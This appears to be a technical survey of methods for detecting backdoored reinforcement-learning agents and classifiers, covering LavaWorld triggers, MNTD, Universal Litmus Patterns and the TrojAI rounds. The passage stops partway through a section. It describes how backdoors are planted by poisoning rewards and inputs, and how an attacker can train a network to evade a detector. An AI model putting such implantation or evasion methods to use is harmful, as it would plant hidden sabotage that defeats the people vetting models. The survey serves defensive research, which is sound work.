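# Detecting backdoored agents with classifiers trained on known benign and backdoored models

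## The detection task: which agents are backdoored, judged without the trigger

A backdoor, or Trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone puts into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, date the first demonstrations to 2017. For example, a backdoored traffic-sign classifier might work well on ordinary signs but label a stop sign as a speed limit when it carries a certain sticker. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, extended the attack to agents, which are networks that choose actions in an environment. Backdoors are a practical concern because many organisations lack the data, computing power or expertise to train a good network, so they download or buy one that somebody else trained, usually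 without its training data.

Whoever receives such an agent would like to know whether it is backdoored before using it, but they don't know the trigger. In one family of methods, researchers collect many agents already known to be benign or backdoored, turn each into a list of numbers, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Much of the evidence about agents comes from TrojAI, a US government research programme whose final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

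### A gridworld agent and its Trojan

An agent, or policy, maps observations of an environment to actions. In LavaWorld, a small gridworld described in *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025), the agent starts in the top-left corner and has to reach a green square in the bottom-right. A line of lava with a single gap blocks the way, and its position changes from one episode to the next. The agent observes only the 7 by 7 squares in front of it, with three numbers per square (what kind of square it is, its colour, and some information about the agent's own state), which makes 147 numbers. It can go forward, turn left or turn right. Reaching the goal at step t earns a reward of 1 − 0.9·t/T, where T is the most steps an episode allows, so an agent that arrives after a tenth of the allowed steps gets 0.91. Everything else, including walking into lava, earns zero.

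In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to favour actions that earned more reward. Because the reward determines the behaviour, an attacker who controls the reward can teach the agent a second behaviour alongside the first. In LavaWorld, the Trojan behaviour is deliberately walking into lava.

*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) defines a trigger as an attribute of an agent's observation that makes the agent pursue an alternative goal. In LavaWorld, the attacker triggers the backdoor by multiplying every number in the observation by a constant or adding a constant to it. No arrangement of squares produces such numbers, so the attacker would have to tamper with the signal between the sensor and the network. An in-distribution trigger needs no tampering because it can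 occur naturally in the environment, though rarely. Ashcraft and Karra added three extra lava squares to their own gridworld and used as the trigger the cross or "T" that these can form with the main line of lava. The resulting agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the pattern and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with it. An attacker could trigger this behavior by arranging objects in the world. The pattern has to be rare, since a common one would trigger the behavior by accident and the owner would notice.

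A clean environment is the ordinary task, with no trigger and an unchanged reward. A poisoned environment is a version of the task that contains triggers and rewards the Trojan behavior. In poisoned LavaWorld, for example, entering lava earns a positive reward and reaching the goal earns zero. Ashcraft and colleagues ran eight clean copies and two poisoned copies in parallel, and a single network learned both tasks. Attackers can implant a Trojan with far less poisoned data. Kiourti and colleagues did so on Atari games by altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%.

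### The task stated formally

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, set the task out for classifiers, and the same form fits agents. Start with a labelled model set

(π₁, b₁), (π₂, b₂), …, (πₘ, bₘ),

where each πᵢ is an entire trained agent and bᵢ is 1 if that agent is backdoored and 0 if it is benign. A feature map F turns any agent into a vector F(π). Training then fits a classifier c to the pairs (F(πᵢ), bᵢ), so that it outputs a number between 0 and 1. Given a new agent π, the detector computes

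D(π) = c(F(π)),

its estimate of the probability that π is backdoored.

An agent's label depends on how it was trained, not on how well it plays. An agent that walks into lava when no trigger is present is still benign if it was trained without a backdoor. In practice, detectors confuse poor performance with backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe false alarms as a major problem throughout TrojAI, and many of them came from networks that were just making errors.

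Each training example also requires a whole training run, so examples are scarce. Even the small fully connected LavaWorld network has more than 20,000 weights, while the largest training set in TrojAI had 238 agents. A classifier that took every weight as input would have far more inputs than examples and could separate the training set perfectly by chance, so most of the design effort goes into F.

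### Why average reward does not separate them

The most obvious feature map runs the agent in the clean environment for a few hundred episodes and records its average reward. It fails because the attacker designs the agent to pass precisely this test. Write R(agent, environment) for the expected total reward. Kiourti and colleagues give the attacker two objectives:

|R(benign, clean) − R(backdoored, clean)| < ε₁

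R(benign, clean) − R(backdoored, poisoned) as large as possible

They add the condition |R(benign, clean) − R(benign, poisoned)| < ε₂, meaning that the trigger hardly changes a benign agent's reward. The reward in these formulas measures performance at the real task. Without this condition, a collapse under the trigger might only show that agents of this kind are fragile. Guo and colleagues set much the same requirements for backdoored image classifiers, using accuracy instead of reward.

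Ashcraft and colleagues measured the clean reward of benign and backdoored agents in four environments, including Randomized LavaWorld, Colorful Memory and Modified Safety Gymnasium. Randomized LavaWorld places lava squares at random, and its trigger is a cross of lava. In Colorful Memory, the agent must remember an object and find its match, and the trigger is a pattern of wall colours. In Modified Safety Gymnasium, a wheeled robot steers towards a target, and the trigger is two blocks that move with the robot, keeping fixed positions around it. Rewards in this environment are on a different scale from the others.

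| Environment | Clean reward, benign agents | Clean reward, backdoored agents | Trojan success rate with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld, convolutional network | 0.91 | 0.92 | 98% |
| LavaWorld, fully connected network | 0.90 | 0.91 | 98% |
| Randomized LavaWorld, both networks | 0.93 | 0.93 | 93% |
| Colorful Memory, small network | 0.91 | 0.97 | 100% |
| Colorful Memory, large network | 0.93 | 0.97 | 100% |
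| Modified Safety Gymnasium, four network sizes | 31 to 33 | 31 | 98% |

Some of this closeness comes from selection, because in the first three environments Ashcraft and colleagues kept only agents with high success rates. They did not filter the 80 Safety Gymnasium agents, but the benign ones still succeeded 99% of the time and the backdoored ones 98%. A sensible attacker would also discard agents that perform badly, since they would not attract users. A careless attacker might release an agent whose poor performance on the clean task hints at the backdoor. Across all the training runs in Randomized LavaWorld, all 496 benign agents reached 95% success on the clean task, compared with 622 of the 741 backdoored ones.

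Colorful Memory is the exception, because the backdoored agents score higher than the benign ones there, so a buyer who rejected low-scoring agents would be rejecting benign agents. Ashcraft and colleagues are unsure why the backdoored agents score higher, but suggest that the additional training needed for the backdoor may also have improved their ordinary behaviour.

### Where a signal may remain

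Average reward summarizes thousands of decisions in a single number, so agents with the same average can still differ in many ways. Detectors look for differences in the weights, the policy's response to ordinary observations, and its response to artificial inputs.

A network that carries a second behaviour has to store it somewhere in its weights. Reese and colleagues describe detectors that compute statistics of the weights, such as means, norms and eigenvalues, and pass them to a standard classifier, without running the agent. But training changes weights for many reasons, and a Trojan can be hard to detect in a large network with spare capacity.

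An agent's response to ordinary observations can reveal a Trojan even when its behaviour looks normal, because a policy network typically assigns a probability to every action, not only the one it takes. For example, one LavaWorld agent in front of the gap might put a probability of 0.98 on going forward, and another 0.80. Both will usually go forward and collect nearly the same reward, but a classifier can use the difference in probabilities. Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, report that Trojans do leave such differences, and that discrepancies in how a policy evaluates its observations identify Trojaned agents even in new environments and with modified architectures.

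Artificial inputs need not look like anything the environment would produce. Xu and colleagues optimise a handful of query inputs together with the classifier, feed the same queries to every network, and use the outputs as the feature vector. A useful query does not have to contain the trigger or resemble it. It only has to draw different outputs from benign and backdoored networks. (Trigger inversion also constructs inputs, but it searches each suspect network for one that activates its Trojan.)

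### What the detector's user needs to have

Detectors that look similar can rely on very different assumptions about access, and comparing their scores means little until those assumptions are stated.

A detector can have white-box or black-box access to the agent. White-box access means having the network's structure and all its weights, which weight analysis requires. Black-box access, as Xu and colleagues define it, means sending inputs and receiving the probability the network gives to each class. For an agent, that would be the probability of each action. This is more access than the term suggests, since a deployed robot shows its owner only the action it took.

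Detectors also differ in whether they need an environment. Weight analysis does not need one. A detector that uses the agent's responses to ordinary observations needs either a clean environment to run the agent in or a stock of recorded observations. A detector that uses artificial queries can judge a new agent without an environment, provided somebody has already prepared the queries and the classifier.

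The defining assumption of this approach is that a labelled set of models is available. The defender can get the set, or a finished detector, from someone else, or can train shadow models, which are benign and backdoored networks made only to serve as examples. Xu and colleagues train shadow models, for which they need a small amount of clean data. Other methods don't need labelled models. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses optimisation to try to restore the trigger, starting from the suspect policy and a clean environment.

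The user never has the suspect agent's trigger, or the poisoned data or environment used to train the Trojan into it. Guo and colleagues explain that when the attacker does all the training, the defender can act only after the network is trained, and the attacker keeps the poisoned test data.

The approach still depends on poisoning, because somebody had to pick a trigger, alter a reward and train an agent on the result to produce each backdoored example in the labelled set. The evaluation team did this in TrojAI, and the defender does it when using shadow models. The person who later runs the detector needs only the resulting classifier. Poisoning agents is slow work. In Randomized LavaWorld, only 99 of the 741 agents that Ashcraft and colleagues trained to carry a Trojan performed it reliably enough to reach 95% success. The classifier is also trained only on the kinds of Trojan that somebody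 thought to build, and a real attacker could build a different kind.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector judges six agents, three backdoored and three benign.

| Agent | Truth | Detector's output | Probability given to the truth | Penalty, −ln of that probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | backdoored | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| B | backdoored | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| C | backdoored | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
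| D | benign | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| E | benign | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| F | benign | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

ROC-AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored agent above a random benign one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Here the detector correctly orders eight of the nine pairs of backdoored and benign agents, all except C and D, so its ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1.0.

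Cross-entropy is calculated from the classifier's outputs themselves. It is the average of the penalties in the last column, here 0.44, and lower is better. A classifier that output 0.5 for every agent would score 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

Cross-entropy can get much worse while ROC-AUC stays the same. Suppose the detector ranks the six agents in the same order but gives more extreme scores: 0.999, 0.998 and 0.99 to A, B and C, and 0.995, 0.01 and 0.001 to D, E and F. ROC-AUC stays at 0.89. Cross-entropy doubles, coincidentally also to 0.89, because the confident mistake on D alone adds 5.3 to the sum that is averaged over the six agents. By cross-entropy, the detector is now worse than one that gives every agent 0.5.

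TrojAI ran into this problem. It began with cross-entropy as its main measure, and Reese and colleagues report that teams spent much of their time calibrating their outputs, and clipped them away from 0 and 1 to avoid the harshest penalties. The programme eventually switched to ROC-AUC, which was reasonable for comparing detectors but does not supply the threshold needed to accept or reject a particular agent. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the table misses C and wrongly flags D. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches all three backdoored agents but still wrongly flags D.

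### When backdoors are rare

How far an alarm can be trusted also depends on how common backdoored agents are, which neither measure takes into account. Suppose a detector flags 95% of backdoored agents and 5% of benign ones. If 1% of 10,000 agents are backdoored, it flags 95 of the 100 backdoored agents and 495 of the 9,900 benign ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are correct.

If half of the agents were backdoored, the same detector's alarms would be right 95% of the time. About half of the 19,264 models that the TrojAI evaluation team built are backdoored, which is a sensible proportion for training and comparing detectors. There is no reason to expect the same proportion among agents from a public repository, where the true rate is unknown. ROC-AUC does not show the difference, because a yes-or-no detector with these error rates has a ROC-AUC of 0.95 whatever proportion of the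 agents is backdoored.

Although only 16% of the alarms are correct, the detector can still be useful if flagged agents are inspected more closely instead of being discarded. It narrows 10,000 agents down to 590, and only 5 of the 9,410 it lets through are backdoored. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to just under 1%, which is hard to measure. The LavaWorld test set in TrojAI held 238 agents, and if about half were benign, 1% of the benign agents would be roughly one agent.

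## Meta Neural Trojan Detection: training a classifier on models the defender makes

A defender who has no labelled set of models can make one. Xu and colleagues built Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) on this idea, releasing it in 2019 and publishing it at a leading security conference in 2021. They designed it for defenders such as the operator of an online model store, who wants to vet uploaded models but has too little data to train good ones. In their experiments, the attacker trains on half of a dataset and the defender gets a separate 2%, which is 1,200 images for MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. They tested MNTD only on classifiers of images, speech, electricity use or text, not on agents.

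### Making the shadow models

The defender first trains 2,048 benign shadow models on the clean data. These have the same architecture as the models under inspection and differ from one another only in their random starting weights. They are inaccurate because the defender has so little data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they label 39% of test images correctly, compared with 61% for benign models trained on the attacker's larger share of the data. MNTD therefore relies on backdoors leaving much the same traces in inaccurate models as in more accurate ones.

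The backdoored shadow models are harder to make, because the defender doesn't know which attack to imitate. Xu and colleagues' answer, which they call jumbo learning, is to imitate a great many. For each backdoored shadow model, the defender draws an attack at random from a broad distribution. The attack consists of a mask m (where the trigger goes), a pattern t, a transparency α, a target label yₜ and the share p of the training data to poison. The trigger turns an input x into

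x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x),

and the attacker changes its label to yₜ. The mask is 1 where the trigger sits and 0 elsewhere, so the rest of the input stays as it was. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 and the trigger's value at that spot is 0.9. With α = 0 the trigger covers the pixel completely and the new value is 0.9. With α = 0.8 the trigger is faint and the new value is 0.34.

For images, four in five of the sampled triggers are squares of between 2 by 2 and 5 by 5 pixels, with random positions and pixel values. The rest cover the whole image faintly. The target label is also random, and p, the share of clean images the defender copies, ranges from 5% to 50%. The defender stamps the trigger on the copies, relabels them, adds them to the originals and trains a network on the result. The defender repeats this 2,048 times, with a new attack each time, to produce the backdoored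 half of the labelled set. The same formula applies to speech, where the mask is a span of 0.05 to 0.2 seconds. For film reviews, the trigger is one or two random words inserted into the text.

### Tuning the queries and the classifier together

MNTD turns each network into a list of numbers by feeding it k queries and joining the outputs. Xu and colleagues use ten queries, so a network with ten classes becomes a list of 100 numbers. A small two-layer neural network takes this list and outputs a score.

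The defender could simply pick the queries at random. But a backdoored network responds to most inputs as a benign one does, so many random queries would reveal little. Instead, the defender looks for the queries x₁, …, xₖ and the classifier weights θ that together minimise

Σᵢ L( c_θ( fᵢ(x₁), …, fᵢ(xₖ) ), bᵢ ),

where fᵢ is the i-th shadow model, bᵢ is its label, c_θ is the classifier and L is the cross-entropy penalty.

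The queries start as random noise. At each step, the defender runs them through some shadow models, passes the outputs to the classifier and measures the error. Because every operation is differentiable, the defender can backpropagate through the classifier and the shadow models to compute how the error depends on each pixel of the queries. The defender then adjusts the classifier's weights and the pixels slightly to reduce the error, while keeping the shadow models fixed.

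All this requires access to the internals of the shadow models, which the defender owns. To judge a suspect model, the defender needs only its outputs on the ten finished queries. Text models are an exception. Because words can't change by small amounts, the defender tunes the vectors into which a network converts words, and so needs access to that layer of the suspect.

Without query tuning, ROC-AUC falls by as much as 30%. The tuned MNIST queries show small local patterns and don't look much like digits. Xu and colleagues speculate that this is because most triggers in the jumbo distribution are also small and local.

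Almost all of the computing time goes into preparation. Each MNIST shadow model took about 12 seconds to train on a single 2018-era graphics card, and the classifier took 125 seconds. Training all of them took around 14 hours. Checking a suspect model then took under 3 milliseconds, while the four rival methods in the comparison took between 27 seconds and 12 minutes per model. Each new task requires a new set of shadow models, so the method suits a store that checks hundreds of models better than somebody who wants to check one.

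### Why not train on benign models alone?

Half of those shadow models exist only because the defender has to guess what attackers might do. It would be neater to train on benign models alone and flag whatever looks different, since that involves no guessing about attacks. Xu and colleagues tried this as well, minimising

½·ℓ₂(θ) + (1/ν)·(1/m)·Σᵢ max(0, ρ − c_θ(F(fᵢ))) − ρ

over the queries, the weights θ and a cut-off ρ. (Here m is the number of benign shadow models, F(fᵢ) is the list of outputs, ℓ₂(θ) measures the size of the classifier's weights, and ν sets how heavily errors count.) The last term pushes the cut-off up and the middle term penalises every benign model that scores below it. After training, a low score means that a model is unlike the benign examples.

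"Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis" compared the two versions on five tasks, with 256 benign models per task and 256 backdoored models per attack. The modification attack replaces a small part of the input with the trigger, and the blending attack mixes the trigger faintly into the whole input.

| Task | Attack | AUC, benign shadow models only | AUC, benign and jumbo shadow models |
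|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | modification | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| MNIST digits | blending | 0.50 or less | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | modification | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | blending | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Spoken commands | modification | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Spoken commands | blending | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Household or business electricity use | modification | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Household or business electricity use | blending | 1.00 | 1.00 |
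| Film reviews | modification | 0.50 or less | 0.89 |

The two-class version averages 0.97. The one-class version is excellent on electricity records but no better than guessing on film reviews, and Xu and colleagues leave the reason to future work. A plausible explanation is that one-class training doesn't teach the classifier which differences matter. The suspect models were all trained on far more data than the shadow models, so they differ from the benign examples in ways unrelated to backdoors.

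### Universal Litmus Patterns

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, arrived at nearly the same design in the same year. They too optimise a few input images jointly with a classifier that takes the networks' outputs as its input, but their classifier is simpler, with a single layer, and their objective adds a penalty that keeps the images smooth. During training they switch off random units in the networks, hoping to make the patterns less dependent on any one architecture.

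The larger difference is in the labelled set. Kolouri and colleagues made 20 small triggers by hand and used ten for the training networks and the other ten for the test networks. They trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks for each dataset and architecture, half of them backdoored, and took the training and test networks from the same pool. So, unlike MNTD, their detector was never tested on networks that were much better trained than the ones it learned from.

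With ten patterns, the AUC was 1.00 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.90 and 0.96 on two architectures for German traffic signs, and 0.92 on a smaller version of ImageNet. With ten images of random noise instead, and the classifier trained in the same way, the AUC was 0.86 on MNIST and between 0.54 and 0.59 on everything else. This is good evidence that detection performance depends mostly on the choice of queries.

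Kolouri and colleagues suggest that the optimisation turns each pattern into a collection of many different triggers, so a network trained on any similar trigger will respond to it. If they are right, a network trained on a trigger unlike those in the collection may not respond.

### Is the detector limited to the triggers it was trained on?

In *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020) argue that the variety of triggers used in training limits how well a classifier trained on benign and backdoored models can work, and that covering all kinds of triggers and models would be almost impossible. Their own method uses trigger inversion instead. Their argument is from principle, though, and Xu and colleagues already had evidence against it.

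"Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis" also tests the classifier trained on the jumbo distribution on attacks outside that distribution. Some use new trigger shapes, such as an apple, a heart or a diagonal line, that cover many more pixels than a 5 by 5 square. Others use a trigger of four separate pixels, one in each corner. An all-to-all attack shifts every class to the next one (a triggered 3 becomes a 4, a triggered 4 becomes a 5), whereas every jumbo attack sends all triggered inputs to a single label. A parameter attack retrains a finished network on inputs reconstructed from the network itself, without the original training data. A latent attack stays inactive until the user adapts the network to their own task.

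| Attack outside the jumbo distribution | AUC on MNIST | AUC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Five new trigger shapes | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| One pixel in each corner | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| All-to-all | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Parameter attack | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Latent attack | 0.99 | 0.93 |

These are strong results, and several of the CIFAR-10 figures are higher than those for attacks inside the distribution. The latent attack is the most convincing case, because other researchers published it after Xu and colleagues first proposed MNTD, so the method couldn't have been designed for it. The one-class version, which should have had the advantage on unfamiliar attacks, scored 0.50 or less on three of the four parameter and latent tests.

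But the new attacks are fairly similar to the old ones. A heart or an apple is larger than the jumbo squares and smaller than the jumbo triggers that cover the whole image, so its size falls between those of two kinds of trigger the classifier was trained on. The all-to-all attack has a new goal but a familiar kind of trigger. In every case the trigger is a fixed pattern laid over an input. Kolouri and colleagues, whose training triggers were much less varied, found that even size could matter. Patterns trained on 7 by 7 triggers detected 5 by 5 ones with an AUC of 0.83, and the reverse gave 0.80. So Harikumar and colleagues seem to state the objection too strongly, but a broad training distribution probably does help.

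Deliberate evasion is harder to detect than an unfamiliar trigger. An attacker who knows the queries and the classifier can train a backdoored network to look benign by adding the detector's score to the training loss. Xu and colleagues found that this always defeated MNTD and barely reduced the network's accuracy or the backdoor's reliability. Kolouri and colleagues' patterns failed in the same way.

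To counter attackers who train against the classifier, Xu and colleagues give it random, untrained weights and tune only the queries to suit it. The defender can draw new weights for each batch of suspect models, so the attacker doesn't know which classifier to train against. Against attackers who know the procedure but not the weights, this version had an average AUC of about 0.89, ranging from 0.76 on blended CIFAR-10 triggers to 0.97 on one of the electricity tasks.

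### The 2022 re-evaluation

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) re-ran the released MNTD code for *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* and found two serious problems, neither of which required an unusual trigger or a skilled attacker.

A buyer needs a threshold to judge a single suspect model. The released code used the median score of the test models, which such a buyer doesn't have. When Qiu and colleagues used the median score of the training shadow models instead, accuracy was about 50% for all ten classifiers they tried, on test sets that were half benign and half backdoored. For one MNIST classifier, the training median was −4.7, while the medians of the two test sets were 15.7 and 17.4, so nearly every model was flagged. The classifier can still be excellent at ranking backdoored models above benign ones, so a defender with some benign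 models trained in the same way as the suspect could set a better threshold, but that defender would have little need to buy a model.

The other problem is the classifier's sensitivity to how the test models were trained, which is worse because it affects the ranking as well. In the released code, the shadow models are trained for 100 passes over their 2% of the data and the test models for four passes over their 50%. On CIFAR-10, both come to about 1,000 weight updates. Qiu and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and changed only the test models' training. When the benign models were trained for eight passes instead of four, AUC for the modification attack fell from 0.96 to about 0.50. Training the backdoored models for one pass instead of four cut AUC for the blending attack to 0.65. Using smaller batches or more data for the benign models also lowered AUC.

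Their explanation is that the classifier gives high scores to networks close to convergence, meaning further training would change them little. A trigger is easy to learn, so the backdoor part of a network's task converges even when the rest hasn't. Among half-trained networks, that alone could make the backdoored ones score higher.

Qiu and colleagues then trained 40 networks of a different, deeper architecture (VGG11) to convergence, half of them backdoored. The detector's AUC was 0.43 when both kinds trained for 50 passes, and 0.13 when the benign ones trained for 100. An AUC of 0.13 means that the detector ranks the benign network as more suspicious in 87% of pairs of one benign and one backdoored network.

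The VGG11 figures are weaker evidence than they look. Forty networks is a small sample, and a new architecture lowers accuracy by itself (Xu and colleagues got between 0.81 and 0.90 on architectures missing from their training set). The experiment with four and eight passes is cleaner because the architecture and the triggers stayed the same. Training benign models for twice as long as backdoored ones is a reasonable test, since a buyer doesn't know how long a downloaded model was trained and has no reason to expect the two kinds to match.

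Qiu and colleagues didn't vary the triggers, so their results don't settle the argument about them. The results do support Harikumar and colleagues' other point, about covering all kinds of models. The jumbo distribution varies the attack in five ways but barely varies the training procedure. A defender could also vary the length of training for both benign and backdoored shadow models, but preparation already takes 14 hours even with training stopped early. Qiu and colleagues point out that training one large network properly takes about an hour, so a user with enough data would do better to train their own.

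### What changes when the model is an agent

Guo and colleagues wrote in 2021 that defending reinforcement-learning agents against backdoors was still an open problem. Two established defences that look for poisoned examples in the training data had failed on backdoored Atari agents, because so little of the data was poisoned. MNTD doesn't look at training data, and Xu and colleagues claim that it works for any differentiable model that computes a list of scores. A policy network that scores possible actions is such a model.

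For an agent, the outputs are action probabilities, so ten queries to a LavaWorld agent, which has three actions, would give 30 numbers. Guo and colleagues list a fixed output size as a working assumption of both MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns, so agents with different sets of actions would need different detectors. The Trojan also affects the outputs differently. A backdoored classifier usually favours one label when the input contains the trigger. Some backdoored agents favour one action, but an agent that has learned to walk into lava must turn left from some positions and go forward from others.

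If the agent has no memory, a query can be a single observation. An agent with memory, such as one trained on Colorful Memory, responds according to what it has already observed, so the query has to be a series of observations. Xu and colleagues did something similar with speech and electricity records, using recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. But a recording is the same whatever the network outputs, while an agent's action affects what it observes next. Fixed queries don't capture this effect. Running the agent in its environment would capture it, but an ordinary simulator doesn't provide the gradients that query tuning needs.

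The defender would also have to rebuild the jumbo distribution. Its formula for stamping a pattern on an input suits triggers that tamper with the observation signal. A cross of lava squares is an arrangement of objects, so the defender would have to build it into the environment. They would also have to choose an altered reward, rather than only a target label as in the image version.

Shadow agents also need much more training than shadow image classifiers. A CIFAR-10 shadow model is trained on about 1,000 images 100 times each, or 100,000 images in total, while the backdoored Atari agents of 2019 were trained on 80 million states, 800 times as many. Many attempts to insert a backdoor also fail. At the 13% success rate in Randomized LavaWorld, producing 2,048 backdoored shadow agents would take about 15,000 training runs. Fewer runs might be enough, since the backdoors in shadow models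 don't have to work very reliably. In Qiu and colleagues' reproduction, those in the CIFAR-10 shadow models worked on only 82% of triggered inputs.

The convergence problem could easily carry over to agents. In Colorful Memory, the backdoored agents outscored the benign ones, possibly because of extra training. A classifier could separate those two groups by how well trained they were and look like a good backdoor detector until someone tested it on a well-trained benign agent.

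A defender might need far fewer than 4,096 shadow agents. Xu and colleagues got good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 256 shadow models, close to the 238 agents in TrojAI's largest training set.

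## The TrojAI reinforcement-learning rounds: a public set of benign and backdoored agents

TrojAI's four public reinforcement-learning rounds contain 1,912 agents, each labelled benign or backdoored. A defender can use them to build a detector without training any agents. Few people would train hundreds of agents just to check one they had downloaded, and some agents need a lot of training. The Colorful Memory agents each needed hundreds of millions of observations.

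### How TrojAI ran its tests

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. IARPA wanted tools that inspect finished models without access to their training data. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Text models followed in 2021, and the first round on agents came in July 2023. By then IARPA had extended the programme from detecting Trojans to removing them as well.

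Different groups built the detectors and the tests. IARPA paid four research teams to write detectors, and outsiders could enter through a public leaderboard. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, describes the programme as a collaboration between IARPA, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST ran the detectors. Ashcraft and colleagues, most of whom work at the Applied Physics Laboratory, developed the environments and triggers for the agents.

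For each detection round, the evaluators trained models and divided them into three sets. NIST published the training set with its labels and kept the test set on its own computers. It let each team submit a detector roughly every 12 hours and posted the scores.

Those scores reveal information about the test set, so a team that keeps whatever changes raise its score can gradually fit its detector to that set without seeing any of its models. The third set, the holdout, was meant to detect this, because it had not guided any team's choices. When the first round closed, several teams met the programme's target on the holdout set as well, and NIST, in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), took this as a sign that they had not overfitted the test set. Later rounds stayed open indefinitely, and NIST used the holdout set only when it wanted to check a detector.

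| Round | Date | Training agents | Test agents | Holdout agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | July 2023 | 238 | 238 | 238 |
| Randomized LavaWorld | August 2023 | 222 | 296 | 296 |
| Colorful Memory | September 2024 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | October 2024 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The programme released fewer training models in later rounds to encourage detectors that need few examples. Randomized LavaWorld was the most extreme case. Majurski (2023), in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*, opened the round with a single example agent and promised more once scores stopped improving. Two detectors scored in that round may therefore have been trained on very different numbers of labelled agents. The leaderboard recorded which release was available when a team submitted.

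Small test sets also make the scores less precise. Suppose half of the test agents are backdoored and a detector's true ROC-AUC is 0.80. The usual formula then gives its score a standard error of about 0.03 on the 238 LavaWorld agents and 0.06 on the 48 Colorful Memory agents. The detector could score 0.70 or 0.90 on Colorful Memory by chance.

### What a detector received for each agent

Teams submitted their detectors as containers, which are single files holding a program and all the software it needs. NIST ran each container once per model on a virtual machine without a network connection, and the detector had to return one probability each time. NIST also suppressed the detectors' log messages, which could have leaked information about the test set. Reese and colleagues explain that sending the test set to the teams would have been simpler, but people might then have studied the models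 by hand, and the programme wanted detectors that work without human help.

According to NIST's *Submission*, the container could use the model file, which gave it white-box access to the weights. It could also use the clean data into which the evaluators had inserted triggers during training, a folder of examples that might help in judging the model, and the training models for the round. From the ninth round onward, every detector needed a mode in which it learns from a supplied set of models, so that NIST could retrain it for similar models without its developers' help.

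The newest version of these instructions covers an object-detection round and doesn't fully apply to agents. An agent has no fixed dataset, because the environment generates its observations as it acts. TrojAI published code for reinforcement-learning environments and for training agents in them, and a team could include a copy of an environment in its container.

It is unclear from the instructions whether the agent rounds supplied sample observations, or whether any of those samples contained a trigger. A detector with even one triggered observation could feed it to the agent and look for a strange action, which is much easier than judging the agent without the trigger. A good leaderboard score is therefore not enough to show that a detector works without triggers, and the detector's description must also show that it used no triggered observations.

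NIST has now released the formerly hidden LavaWorld test agents and the holdout agents. The test agents are in *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023), a series of NIST data releases. This is useful for research, but anyone who reports a score on these sets today could have tuned the detector on them first.

TrojAI switched from cross-entropy to ROC-AUC after experience with the early detectors. Many of them were usually right at a threshold of 0.5, but cross-entropy penalised them for poor calibration. The programme mainly wanted to know whether detectors could distinguish backdoored models from benign ones.

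### The four environments

| Environment | Network | Trigger | Triggered behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | small convolutional or fully connected | every number in the observation shifted or multiplied by a constant | enter any lava square |
| Randomized LavaWorld | convolutional or fully connected | a cross of five lava squares | enter a lava square in the cross |
| Colorful Memory | convolutional with recurrent layers | particular colours on certain wall squares | go to the wrong object |
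| Modified Safety Gymnasium | fully connected, two or three hidden layers | two blocks that keep fixed positions around the robot | drive to the red hazard |

In LavaWorld, the attacker either adds a whole number between 20 and 200 to every value in the observation or multiplies every value by a whole number between 10 and 24. The choice varies from agent to agent. Unmodified values run from 0 to 10, so adding even 20 puts them all out of range.

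The poisoned reward for entering lava shrinks the longer the agent takes. (The formula that Reese and colleagues print does not match their description. It would give zero for lava and reward the agent for reaching the goal slowly, which would not teach this Trojan.)

A defender could run a LavaWorld agent in the clean environment indefinitely without encountering the trigger. But they wouldn't need a detector to block it, since rejecting observations that contain numbers above 10 would stop nearly every attack of this kind. LavaWorld is therefore a convenient first test, but it doesn't model a serious attacker well.

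### Triggers that the clean environment can produce

The other three environments use in-distribution triggers, which any such check would miss because every part of the observation is ordinary. Randomized LavaWorld places ten lava squares at random on an 11 by 11 grid, and five of them occasionally form a cross. The attacker needs to change only the reward. Once the agent has seen the cross during training, it is rewarded for the rest of the episode only for entering one of the cross's five squares.

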